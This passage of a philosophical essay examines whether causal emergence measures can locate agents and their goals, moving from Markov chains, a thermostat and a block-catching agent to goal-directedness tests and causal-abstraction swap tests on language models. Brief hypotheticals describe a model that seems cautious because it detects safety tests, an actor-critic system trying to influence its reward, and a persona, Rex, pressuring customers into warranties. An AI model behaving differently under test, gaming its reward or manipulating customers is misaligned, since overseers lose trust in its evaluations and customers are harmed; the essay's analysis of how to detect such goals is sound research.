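| Range of inputs | EI of the separate steps (bits) | EI after merging (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
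| 0 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | 2.22 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.33 |

The unit is the same in every row. A wider range only adds inputs that all have the same effect, just as one can add noisy states to the eight-state chain. An analyst could use only the values that occur while the network performs its task, but then the score would depend on the data, which Marrow and colleagues wanted to avoid.

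### Learned representations and language models

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, used Rosas and colleagues' quick test for synergy to study a larger network. They connected 500 units at random, kept those connections fixed, and trained a layer of ten units on top to help predict the motion of chaotic systems.

The learned representation's score was negative throughout, even after a correction for information shared by pairs of units. This is expected when the test is applied to so many units, so Rajpal and Goodman interpret only the trend. The score fell for about the first ten passes through the training data and then rose. When they scrambled the order of the values the network had to predict, the score fell but didn't recover, so the later rise seems to depend on learning how the systems change over time.

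They also trained networks with different settings, such as how strongly the 500 units respond to their input, and measured how much about those settings could still be detected from the learned representations. The result rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, where 1 means nothing detectable. This is direct evidence of multiple realisability in artificial networks, since different sets of units came to support nearly the same coarse description. Both measures rely on observed activity, although in a simulated network the researchers could have set the units' activity directly.

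As of December 2026, no study appears to have found a privileged macroscale in a large language model. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Mitchell and Krakauer (2025) argue that emergence requires new coarse variables, with rules of their own that let us ignore the details. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes how water flows without tracking its molecules. Krakauer and colleagues find this idea missing from almost all discussions of emergence in language models, although researchers often call the models' abilities "emergent".

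Noise injection would be hard to use on a model of that size. In the tests by Marrow and colleagues, EI levelled off within ten million samples only for layers of up to six units. With eight bins per unit, a six-unit layer has 262,144 possible states. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10³⁰⁰, even with only two bins per unit, and nearly all of these states would never occur in response to any text.

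Researchers could instead train NIS+ on a language model's recorded activity. They would still have to choose the range, the number of macro-variables and the acceptable error. But they could test the macroscale it found by changing the model's activity directly and checking whether the macro-variables had the predicted effects, which nobody could do with the 830 film-watchers.

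## Does causal emergence locate agents and their purposes?

A researcher who found a good macroscale in a network would still have to show that something at that scale has goals. In 2017, Hoel argued in *Agent Above, Atom Below* that agents, with their intentions and goal-oriented behaviour, emerge causally from the microscopic physics beneath them. He wrote the essay for a contest on how mindless mathematical laws can give rise to aims and intention. (Aguirre, Foster and Merali, in *Wandering Towards a Goal*, published enhanced versions of the prize-winning entries.)

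Hoel assumes that we can describe people as having goals, since we all do it every day. He wants to know whether those goals have any effects or whether, as in Kim's exclusion argument, particles alone cause what people do. He told Quanta Magazine that the excuse "my atoms made me do it" might be provably untrue.

### From scales to agents

We can reconstruct Hoel's argument as four premises and a conclusion:

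Premise 1: Many arrangements of atoms can realise the same state of an agent, such as Romeo's intention to reach Juliet.

Premise 2: If one scale has more effective information than another, it provides the better causal model of the system.

Premise 3: In agents, some scale far above the atoms has more effective information than the atoms do.

Premise 4: Some of an agent's causal relationships run through its environment, and a description of the agent's own atoms leaves them out.

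Conclusion: A description in terms of atoms fails as a causal model of an agent, and the agent's goals are genuine causes.

If there is a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo can climb over it or find a way round, and Hoel doesn't think it matters exactly how he does it. A model that tracks every atom overfits, in the statistical sense that it treats accidental details as important. It also underfits, because it misses the causal relationships that run through Romeo's surroundings. Hoel therefore calls the attempt to describe an agent in terms of atoms "a failure of causal model fitting". He adds that agents keep their identity while constantly replacing their matter, so a causal model of particular atoms soon stops being a model of the agent.

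Few people would deny the first premise. Aaronson disputed the second, since a macroscale's extra bits disappear when both scales use the same interventions. The third is a conjecture. Hoel suggests that each science may emerge causally from the one below it, with agents somewhere above biological mechanisms and below economics. But nobody has calculated the effective information of a person's atoms or intentions, and his demonstrations use small Markov chains. He also warns that averaging isn't enough to produce causal emergence. The average of many die rolls is predictable, but it isn't causally emergent, because each roll is independent of the last.

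Hoel leaves open how many levels could have goals. If the highest-scoring level has all the causal power, at most one level of a system can have goals that have effects. If each level has a share, a cell and the animal it belongs to might both have such goals.

### Purposes that run through the environment

Hoel's account of purpose depends on an agent's surroundings at least as much as on scale. He asks us to imagine working out which states of Romeo's brain lead to which others while the brain is isolated, and then connecting it to the world. The causal structure might stay as sparse as before or become noisy. But it might also gain orderly new paths, because what Romeo does changes what he sees, which changes what he thinks next.

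Hoel regards these additional paths as either purposive or what makes an agent look purposive, and he is neutral about which. Nobody could find them by examining the brain alone. He compares the change to connecting the outputs back to the inputs in a network whose signals had run only from inputs to outputs. He doesn't give a formal definition, but he suggests measuring how much the causal structure changes when the system meets its environment.

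We can calculate effective information for a thermostat with two elements, a sensor and a heater. The sensor is on when the room is cold, and the heater copies the sensor's previous state. If we remove the thermostat from the room and switch the sensor on and off at random, the heater still copies the sensor, but the sensor no longer depends on the heater. The effective information is 1 bit. In the room, the sensor turns off after the heater has been on and turns on after it has been off. Each of the four combined states then leads to a different next state, so the effective information is 2 bits, and the extra bit comes from the room.

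Now replace the heater with a lamp that copies what a light sensor detected a moment ago, and put a mirror in front of it so that the sensor detects the lamp:

| Surroundings | Sensor's next state | Effective information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 1 |
| A room that the heater warms | Opposite of the heater's state | 2 |
| A mirror that reflects the lamp | Same as the lamp's state | 2 |

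The mirror adds exactly as much causal structure as the room does. But the thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it strays, whereas the lamp repeats whatever pattern it started with. A measure of added causal structure would therefore need something more to distinguish a system with a purpose from one that only repeats a pattern. Hoel might not mind this, since he regards purposiveness as a matter of degree, with humans perhaps having orders of magnitude more of it than a bacterium, but this measure would give the lamp as much of it as the thermostat.

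Neither example involves grouping states. The environment adds to the causal structure at the scale we started with. If a physicist described the atoms of Romeo, the wall and Juliet together, that description would also include the paths through the environment. So the fourth premise is a reason to describe more of the world rather than to describe it more coarsely. Hoel writes that microscale descriptions without purposes are "like a low dimensional slice of a high dimensional object". That comparison fits a description of Romeo's brain that leaves out Verona, but not a microscale description that includes both.

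### Free will

In 2017, Hoel thought causal emergence could answer the claim that your particles acted and you didn't, but that it couldn't by itself answer fatalism or the view that consciousness has no effects. He has since gone further, suggesting that free will requires psychological scales to dominate a person's causal workings. In the terms of his revised theory, such a person would be top-heavy, meaning that most of the gains in CP would come from coarse scales.

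The newer suggestion has two difficulties. First, CP tends to favour the last few mergers, so the scale that contributes most may be too coarse to describe anyone's reasons. For example, "awake or asleep" might contribute more than "wants to apologise". Second, psychological causes can dominate even when a person isn't free. A smoker who can't resist a cigarette acts on a craving, which is as psychological as a considered decision. Free will may need effective psychological states, but we would still have to know which of them count as the person's own choice.

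### An agent made of logic gates

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) provides the most concrete test. It simulates an agent three units wide that moves left and right while blocks fall towards it one at a time, drifting sideways. The agent has to catch blocks of size 3 and 6 and avoid blocks of size 4 and 5. Each of its two sensors detects only whether a block is directly above, so the agent has to work out a block's size as the block moves. It succeeds in 97.7% of trials.

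Artificial evolution had already produced a brain for this task, with two sensors, two motors and three elements between them called A, B and C. Albantakis and colleagues replaced each of A, B, C and the two motors with a "black box" of 10 to 17 simple logic gates. Including the sensors, the microscale has 72 elements. The gates in a box take four small time steps to do what the original element did in one. At the macroscale, a box is on or off if its single output gate is on or off at every fourth step, and everything else inside the box is ignored.

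The researchers compared the two scales using integrated information (Φ), the main quantity in integrated information theory. To calculate Φ, one measures how strongly the current state of each element and combination of elements constrains the system's previous and next states. One then cuts the connections from one part of the system to the rest, choosing the cut that changes these constraints least. Φ is the size of that change. It is zero if some part of the system only sends signals to the rest or only receives them. The theory treats a set of elements as a causal entity with its own boundary if Φ is at a maximum for that set.

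A, B and C contain 43 of the gates. At a moment when A and C were on and B was off, the results were:

| | 43 gates | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Elements and combinations that contribute | 55 | 5 |
| Average strength of each | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Φ of the whole | 0.032 | 0.213 |

The weakest point was a single connection inside box B. Cutting it affects only the two gates it joins at the microscale, but at the macroscale the cut also changes how A and C constrain B, which is why Φ is more than six times as high there. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the system of three boxes is more autonomous than the set of gates that make it up. They made the cuts between gates at both scales, so the macroscale's higher Φ couldn't result simply from weak connections being hidden inside the boxes.

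A system gets a high Φ by having no weak point, which is different from having a lot of causal structure. If we multiply the number of contributions by their average strength, we get about 8.8 for the gates and 1.35 for the boxes. The gates have more constraint in total, but it is spread so widely that cutting one connection disturbs very little of it. Φ is a reasonable test of whether something holds together as a unit, but it doesn't show that the boxes do causal work that the gates don't.

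The calculation also treats all previous states at a given scale as equally probable, so the two values of Φ come from different sets of trials, as the two values of effective information do. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to Φ, so we can't conclude that this mismatch produces the gain. But we don't know how much of the gain would remain if the trials matched.

### What caused the move to the left?

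At that moment the agent was moving left, with its left motor on and its right motor off. Albantakis and colleagues looked for the cause of each motor's state and for a cause of the two together. They score a cause by how much more probable it is given the effect than without it. The left motor's output gate is an AND gate. If we know only that it came on, the probability that both of its inputs were on rises from 1/4 to 1, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The right motor's output gate is also an AND gate. If we know only that it stayed off, the probability that a particular input was off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives 0.415 bits.

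| Effect | Cause among the gates | Cause among the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Left motor on | Both inputs on (2 bits) | First sensor off, A off, C on (1.30 bits) |
| Right motor off | One input off (0.415 bits) | A off (0.25 bits) |
| Both together: "move left" | None | First sensor off, A off, C on (0.35 bits) |

The bottom row gives the main result. The two output gates share no inputs, so at the microscale each has its own immediate cause and nothing accounts for the combination. At the macroscale, the combination has a cause that isn't just the sum of the causes of its parts. This cause is about 1.27 times as probable (0.35 bits) given the whole action as it would be if we considered the two motors separately. Albantakis and colleagues take this to show that only the macroscale explains why the agent moved left.

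In the other two rows, the causes of the single motor states are stronger at the microscale. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty about the starting states of the gates inside the motor boxes, which the macroscale has to average over. So the macroscale has one cause that the microscale lacks, but its causes aren't stronger in general.

Even that advantage depends on how far back we look. "A off" means that the output gate of box A is off, so the macroscale cause consists of one sensor and two gates in particular states at a particular moment. Someone with only the wiring diagram could follow the connections from those elements to both motors. The microscale analysis doesn't identify them as the joint cause because it goes back one microscale step at a time, and a macroscale step is four times as long. I think the result bears more on the right timescale for explaining an action than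 on whether gates or boxes are the real causes.

Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes of the move to the left back through 31 small steps to the beginning of the trial, adding up how much each gate contributed. After an initial stretch, the contributions peaked every four steps at the output gates of A, B and C. The trace therefore recovered the timescale of the boxes and the gates that represent them without assuming any grouping. A similar trace might suggest where to look for a macroscale in a network whose organisation is unknown. But in this network, the researchers had given each box a single output, so all of its influence had to pass through one gate.

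### A boundary and a cause, but not an aim

The agent shows that Φ can be higher at a macroscale in a fully deterministic system. But Albantakis and colleagues designed the boxes and made the environment change at the same rate as the boxes rather than the gates. They hope to find out whether agents evolve such layers by themselves, perhaps in environments that change more slowly than the agents' parts.

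The researchers also couldn't check every alternative. The 43 gates have almost 9 trillion subsets, even before counting the ways to group each one. The standard software couldn't calculate Φ for all 43 gates at once, so the researchers examined each box separately and took the weakest cut they found. They accept that a smaller set of gates, or a scale between the gates and the boxes, might have a higher Φ. The three boxes are therefore the best candidate they could examine, but this doesn't show that the boxes are the agent's one true level.

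The entity they found also excludes the parts that sense blocks and move the body. The sensors only send signals to A, B and C, and the motors only receive them, so any system that includes either has a Φ of zero. The researchers say that the sensors and motors are technically part of the environment. This is strange for a theory of agents, because the thing that catches blocks is surely the whole device, though it may be right for a theory of what exists for itself.

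Suppose we swap the motors' connections to the agent's body, so that it moves right whenever it would have moved left. The motors send nothing back to A, B and C, so Φ is still 0.213 for the same internal state. But the agent now steers the wrong way, and nobody watching would say it was trying to catch blocks of size 3 and 6. The purpose we ascribed to it depended on how its core was connected to the world, much as the purpose of Dennett's thermostat mechanism depends on what it regulates. The study locates a boundary and the cause of a movement, but it doesn't identify anything in A, B or C that stands for catching a block.

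Φ also fits poorly with Hoel's own account of purpose. He looks for purposes in causal paths that leave the brain and return through the environment. When researchers calculate Φ, they hold everything outside the candidate system fixed, which removes those paths.

The same purpose can also occur with or without a macroscale. Albantakis and colleagues point out that their agent behaves exactly like one in which A, B, C and the motors are single elements with nothing inside them. We would ascribe the same aim to both agents, though the relevant elements belong to a macroscale in one and are the microscale in the other. A third agent could store its sensor readings in a chain of delays and calculate each move from them without any feedback. Because the trials are short, it could in principle do equally well at catching blocks, yet its Φ would be zero at every scale. If we used Φ to locate purposes,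 we would have to conclude that this agent has none.

Hoel accepts part of this objection. He says that causal emergence can occur without purposive behaviour, as it does in the indicator lamp, but he doubts that purposive behaviour can exist without causal emergence. He could reply that a purpose explains an action only if it helps to bring the action about, so we have to establish that a level has causal power before we ask what anything at that level is for. On this view, causal emergence supplies a precondition for explaining behaviour by goals, but should not be expected to supply the goals.

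The reply is right that a goal with no effects explains nothing, but a goal can have effects even if its level doesn't score higher than the levels below. Engineers can in principle run any program on reversible logic gates, so that no two states of the machine lead to the same next state. Imagine such a machine playing chess against itself. Hoel agrees that a reversible system taken as a whole can't have causal emergence. Yet we would still explain White's knight sacrifice by saying that White was trying to force checkmate.

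Hoel could answer that White is only part of the machine, and that a part can have causal emergence because the rest of the machine disturbs it. That may be true, but we can accept the explanation without knowing whether it is. White's aim can pass List's test for intentions whichever scale has the higher score, because the aim can make the difference to whether White gives up the knight.

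## Could it settle the level at which an AI system has goals?

Causal emergence suggests that we could locate a system's goals by scoring every description of the system on a measure of causation and choosing the level with the highest score. If this worked, we could settle disputes about whether a goal belongs to a language model, to one part of it or to a character it is playing by calculation.

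Nobody seems to have defended the rule in quite this form. In the 2025 preprint of the revised theory, Hoel suggests that the theory may contribute to AI safety and to interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), for example by analysing the multiscale structure of neural networks. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel say that any merger of humans with AI, such as through brain implants, must preserve the causal relevance of human psychology. Both suggestions are much weaker than the rule, since a chart of the scales at which a network works could help someone look for its goals without showing where they are. But Hoel's account of agents points towards the rule, and we can try the rule on a system small enough to work out by hand.

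### A walker with a target

A walker stands on one of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, and its target is either square 0 or square 3. At each step it moves one square towards its target, and it stays there once it arrives. The target never changes. Four positions and two targets give eight states.

Nothing here is random, but some states converge. A walker with target 3 will be on square 3 at the next step whether it is now on square 2 or square 3. If an analyst sets all eight states equally often, four of the possible next states have a probability of 1/8 and two have a probability of 1/4. The entropy of the next state is 2.5 bits, and there is no noise to subtract, so the effective information (EI) is 2.5 bits out of a possible 3. We can also describe the walker by its target alone or by its position alone, and look at what happens after one step or after three:

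| Description | EI, one step (bits) | CP, one step | EI, three steps (bits) | CP, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and position | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Target only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Position only | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Over one step, the full description has the most EI, so the first theory ranks it above the description that mentions only the target. CP, the score in the revised theory, reverses this order. Grouping by target is the only one of the 4,140 possible groupings with a CP of 1. Every walker ends up resting on its target, so only two of the eight states last, and no grouping with more than two macrostates can have one-to-one transitions.

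The rule succeeds here if we use CP. The calculation picks out the variable that we would call the walker's goal, without any information about what the states mean. Over three steps, the first theory gives a closer result. Every walker has arrived by then, so the starting position no longer matters, and the full description ties with the target at 1 bit. That seems sensible, since goals usually explain where something ends up better than they explain its route.

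However, the goal alone doesn't predict the walker's next move. Someone who says "it will move right, because it wants to reach square 3 and it's on square 1" is using both the target and the position. Dennett's intentional stance likewise needs both a system's goals and its information. Explaining the walker's move this way needs the full description, which has a CP of 0.83. The rule therefore finds the level at which the goal is a variable on its own, which is coarser than the level at which the goal explains each step.

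### The same scores without a goal

Suppose a ball is on a track with two valleys and can be at one of four heights in each. At each step it rolls down to the next height until it reaches the bottom, where it stays. If we match each valley with a target and each height with a distance from the target, the ball has the same transition matrix as the walker. "Which valley" has a CP of 1, and "which valley and what height" has a CP of 0.83.

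When a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, few people would say that it wants to get there, except as a figure of speech. The bottom is an attractor, a state in which a system settles from many starting points. If a system with a goal has the same transition matrix as the ball, any score calculated from the matrix alone must be the same for both, so no such score can distinguish a goal from an attractor. This applies to EI, CP, the reversibility measure and any future measure whose only input is the matrix.

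A defender of the rule could add states in which a wall blocks the way, and a walker that could go round walls would then have a different matrix from the ball. But the evidence for a goal would be a particular pattern in the matrix, in which the walker reaches the same place by different routes. Neither EI nor CP gives that pattern any special weight, so a pinball that bounced reliably from each wall into a different pocket could score just as well.

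### Levels inside a language model

Suppose a company runs an online shop with several copies of a language model. One copy plays a pushy salesman called Rex, who talks a customer into buying a warranty. Several things might have had the goal of selling it:

- some pattern in the model's activations, the numbers that its units pass to one another
- a feature, meaning a direction in those numbers that stands for something such as persuasion
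- the model as a whole
- Rex
- the team of copies that runs the shop

Only some of these are coarser descriptions of others. Features fit the idea of a macroscale best, and they fit it fairly well. Researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes activations as combinations of a few features at a time. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) treats this as a search for a causal abstraction of the original network. Rex fits less well, because a different model could play him and the same model could later play his rival. The team is a larger system rather than a coarser description of one copy, and EI and CP compare descriptions of a single system whose boundary someone has already drawn.

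Suppose we settle on one copy. Computer chips suppress noise, so if the model always outputs the most probable next word, the same text almost always leads to the same continuation. A macroscale then has little noise to average away, so its gains must come mostly from degeneracy, where different states lead to the same result, as in the network of six AND gates.

The amount of degeneracy depends on what we count as the model's state. Suppose a model's last layer has 4,096 activations of 16 bits each, and its vocabulary has 100,000 words. The activations can carry up to 65,536 bits, but the choice of a word carries at most 16.6, so an enormous number of activation patterns must lead to the same word. If we group the patterns by the word they produce, the link from group to word becomes one-to-one, and its EI reaches the full 16.6 bits. The macroscale with the highest EI therefore consists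 of states such as "about to write *Paris*". These states determine the next word exactly, but we can't tell from them what the model is trying to do.

If we instead count the whole transcript as the model's state, the degeneracy disappears. Two different transcripts can't lead to the same next transcript, because the next one is the old one with a word added. Without noise or degeneracy, there is almost no room for causal emergence, at least until the transcript no longer fits in the model's memory. So the same model writing the same sentence can have a huge amount of causal emergence or nearly none, depending on what we count as its state.

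Weighting all states equally causes more trouble here than it did for the walker, because all of the walker's states can occur. As with noise injection, most trials would use activations that no text produces. The few trials that resembled realistic conversations, where a goal might be visible, would hardly affect the score.

Researchers also couldn't search all the groupings. The largest system that Jansma and Hoel analysed has 40 states, and six features that can each be on or off already have 64. Researchers would have to decide in advance which groupings to consider, and they would probably include the ones they already suspected of being goals.

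In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer and colleagues set a different standard, which doesn't involve a score. They require coarse variables that screen off the network's weights and activations, meaning that once we know the variables, the weights and activations add nothing to our predictions. They don't think evidence from behaviour alone is enough.

One example is OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They then found a representation of the board in its activations. In 2025 Krakauer and colleagues considered this a possible but uncertain case of emergence, because one study had described the representation as a large bag of heuristics and they thought the evidence that the model used it to choose moves was weak.

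Screening off would be good evidence that a level is worth using, but it isn't evidence of goals. Krakauer and colleagues point out that every engineered system has to screen off irrelevant microscopic details. A pocket calculator does this very well, and we don't attribute goals to it. But they also call folk psychology, our everyday talk of beliefs and desires, a successful coarse theory of people. A similar theory might turn out to be the right coarse description of some AI systems. To find out, we would need to test specifically for beliefs and desires.

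### Tests that mention goals

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three in a row. The cheese is on the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. If it chooses to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.7.

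Now an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the change will choose left in order to slide right. It will also choose differently if the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left. The experimenter can also make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

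This test separates the walker from the ball only if the walker can learn. The ball won't adapt to anything, and neither will a walker with the fixed rule "if the target is on the right, push right". If we reverse that walker's controls, it will walk away from its target forever, much as the block-catching agent steers the wrong way when we swap its motor connections. A walker that learned from its mistakes would adapt. Before the change, all three systems can have the same matrix.

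Kenton and colleagues accept that a thermostat fails the test for the same reason. If the heater started cooling the room, the thermostat would carry on as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, they say the training process is an agent but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

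A language model complicates this division. Its weights may be fixed, but we can tell it in English that the controls are reversed, as Kenton and colleagues suggest telling a human. If it then acts differently to reach the same result, it passes the test without retraining. So the model together with its instructions can have a goal even if we don't count its training as part of the system.

Someone still has to choose the variables for the test. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on this choice, and that coarse-graining may affect whether the algorithm finds any agents.

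Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. In a detailed model, both parts are agents. The actor's goal is a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is to make accurate estimates. A coarser model leaves out the critic and has one agent, whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, but they consider a third model mistaken. It includes both parts but treats only the critic as an agent, which suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

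That is probably the best example of how levels relate to goals. Two levels can have different goals at the same time, and choosing one by its causal score would leave out something true about the other. Some descriptions are still better than others, since the experiments rule out the third model.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's intentional stance with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random. Because agents can pursue goals imperfectly, the paper considers all levels of competence. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that would achieve the goal that well, then keeps whichever of these behaviours predicts the system best.

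In their simplest example, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the MEG is 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always gets the cheese. In bits, these values are 0.28 and 1, which exactly match the EI from the cheese's position to the mouse's movement.

The two measures give different results if the mouse ignores the cheese and moves according to the colour of a lamp. The EI from the lamp to the movement is 1 bit, as high as for the best cheese-seeker, but the MEG for getting cheese is zero. This is because any reliable link raises a causal score, while MEG rises only if the link serves or thwarts a stated outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues say that one could give this value a negative sign.

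We can also apply MEG to a single step by the walker from each of the eight states, where it chooses between left and right and there is a wall at each end. If the goal depends only on position, the MEG is zero, because the walker goes left as often as right from any square. If the goal is to be near the target, the MEG reaches its maximum of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues similarly argue that we can fully recognise the goal-directedness of agents that follow instructions only if we include the instruction among the variables. But the ball also gets 0.69 if we treat rolling up and rolling down as its options and a low height as its goal. MEG measures how useful it is to assume a goal, and assuming that the ball seeks low ground predicts its movement perfectly.

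Choosing the highest score would also go wrong with MEG. Any deterministic system has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, because we can always invent a goal of doing exactly what it did. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues don't think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be very insightful. They also prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variable, its MEG for the nearer variable is at least as high. For example, if an agent is working towards an outcome next week and can affect it only through what happens tomorrow, its MEG will be at least as high for what happens tomorrow.

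MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in experiments where an agent in a small grid has to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the MEG for reaching it fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But when they used a program to search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the MEG stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares in the region, so the best-fitting goal was narrower than the agent's actual goal.

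Such cases support Rajcic and Søgaard's point that it is hard to tell a goal from a more specific version of it. Rex, for example, might want to sell this warranty or any warranty, or just to please his employer. The walker's states, including its target, are defined in advance. For a real system, we have to choose how coarsely to describe both the goal and the thing that has it, and a causal score for the system's internal states settles only part of the question.

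Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two attempts to improve on purely behavioural measures. Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what an agent can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This helps to separate an agent that doesn't want something from one that can't get it. Xu and Rivera instead train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's activations, using examples from models trained with either sparse or dense feedback. The classifiers therefore depend on the assumption that sparse feedback produces goal-directed models.

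*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches in a setting much like the walker's. A language model had to move through a two-dimensional grid to a goal. It performed about as well when the researchers transformed the grid without changing its difficulty. They could decode a coarse map from the model's activations, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before acting, its activations carried less information about the map and more about the next move.

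This is better evidence of a goal than any score for a whole network, because it connects behaviour with internal states that represent the goal. But decoding a map doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers also found that the model encoded the map non-linearly, which makes the connection harder to test.

### Algorithms that fit too easily

The most developed way to test whether a network uses a coarse variable comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) reports that researchers have made the theory's main experiment practical for large language models. In this experiment, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be using, which computes the variable as an intermediate step. They run the network on two different inputs and copy the part of its activations that is supposed to hold the variable from one run into the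 other. If the network is using the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm predicts.

Swapping a model's internal values between runs avoids one problem with effective information (EI), because the inserted values come from real inputs rather than random noise. It also tests a specific hypothesis. For example, a researcher could propose that a model moving through a grid has a variable for its destination, swap that variable's value between two runs, and see whether the model changes course.

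But the variable may not correspond to particular units, so researchers train a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on how complicated these maps can be, any algorithm for a task can be fitted to any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important assumption is that each layer still contains all the information in the input. A powerful enough map can then compute the variable from the activations, and set them so that the network gives the predicted answer, even if the network itself doesn't compute that variable.

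The problem is worse in practice than the theorem suggests. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then have Kristi give something to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names. With complicated maps, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time in untrained language models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task.

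Simple maps did better at distinguishing the models: linear maps, which in this study could only rotate or reflect the space of activations, came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training. The theorem also guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Causal abstraction can therefore still be useful, but the results show that its conclusions depend on an assumption about how networks store information. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated the maps may be. For the language model in the grid, a linear map might miss a real destination, and a complicated map might find a destination even in a model that doesn't have one.

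*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this theorem with an older worry in philosophy, that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system carries out any computation. The theorem shows that causal requirements, which many had presumed would solve this problem, do so only if we also restrict what can count as a variable, perhaps to "natural" ones. The groupings in causal emergence raise the same difficulty. For example, "about to write *Paris*" is a perfect cause because we built the answer into the grouping.

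Even simple maps can identify false features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a copy of a normal English model with one extra unit. The unit records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but it isn't connected to anything later in the network. A map can combine this unit with the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. Swapping the combined variable between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", even though the model has no rule that women take plural verbs. Using linear maps, the researchers found similar false features in real models, both in grammar and in adding two-digit numbers. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient.

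In the same way, a model could appear to have a goal it doesn't have. Suppose a model has one direction that distinguishes safety tests from ordinary conversations and an unrelated direction that makes its answers more cautious. A map that joined them could make it seem that the model is cautious because it is being tested. Someone who relied on the swap test alone might conclude that the model is trying to fool its testers.

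### A causal score as a filter

More modestly, researchers could use a causal score as a filter. They can't run a goal test on every possible grouping of units, so they might first discard those with low scores. This would remove most random groupings, and it would have kept the walker's target. It would also have kept the ball's valley, but the goal test is meant to rule that out.

The trouble is that a filter could also throw away real goals. Suppose the walker sometimes changes its mind, so that after each step there is a 20% chance that its target switches to the other end. At every step it still moves towards whichever target it has. But its present target is now a poorer guide to its next one:

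| Description | Steady walker: EI, CP | Changeable walker: EI, CP |
|---|---|---|
| Target and position | 2.5 bits, 0.83 | 2.14 bits, 0.71 |
| Target only | 1 bit, 1 | 0.28 bits, 0.28 |

On either measure, the target now scores far below the full description. The target scores higher on CP only if the walker switches in fewer than about 3% of its steps. The steady walker's target scored well on CP because it persisted, which isn't the same as the walker pursuing it. Many of a language model's goals may last only for one request, and the filter would be most likely to miss those. It would also miss White's aim in the chess machine built from reversible gates. When people are looking for dangerous goals, missing one is usually worse than testing a few harmless candidates.

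A better first requirement is that interventions be unambiguous. Kenton and colleagues already ask that it be clear how to measure and set each variable, and their test makes little sense otherwise. If two ways of giving a model the same supposed goal affect its choices differently, we haven't found a goal we can test. The walker's target passes in both versions, provided we also track the walker's position, because there is only one way to set the target. This requirement doesn't depend on how often the target changes or how many states we divide it into. A causal score could still help researchers decide which candidates to test first, as long as they don't reject a level merely because it scores badly.

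In the shop, a researcher could tell the model that this customer buys only when nobody pushes. If Rex stops pushing but still tries to sell the warranty, then selling was his aim and pushing was a means to it. The researcher could also remove Rex and see whether the other copies find another way to sell warranties, which would suggest that the team has the aim too. Both experiments could succeed, and neither requires knowing whether Rex or the team had the higher CP.
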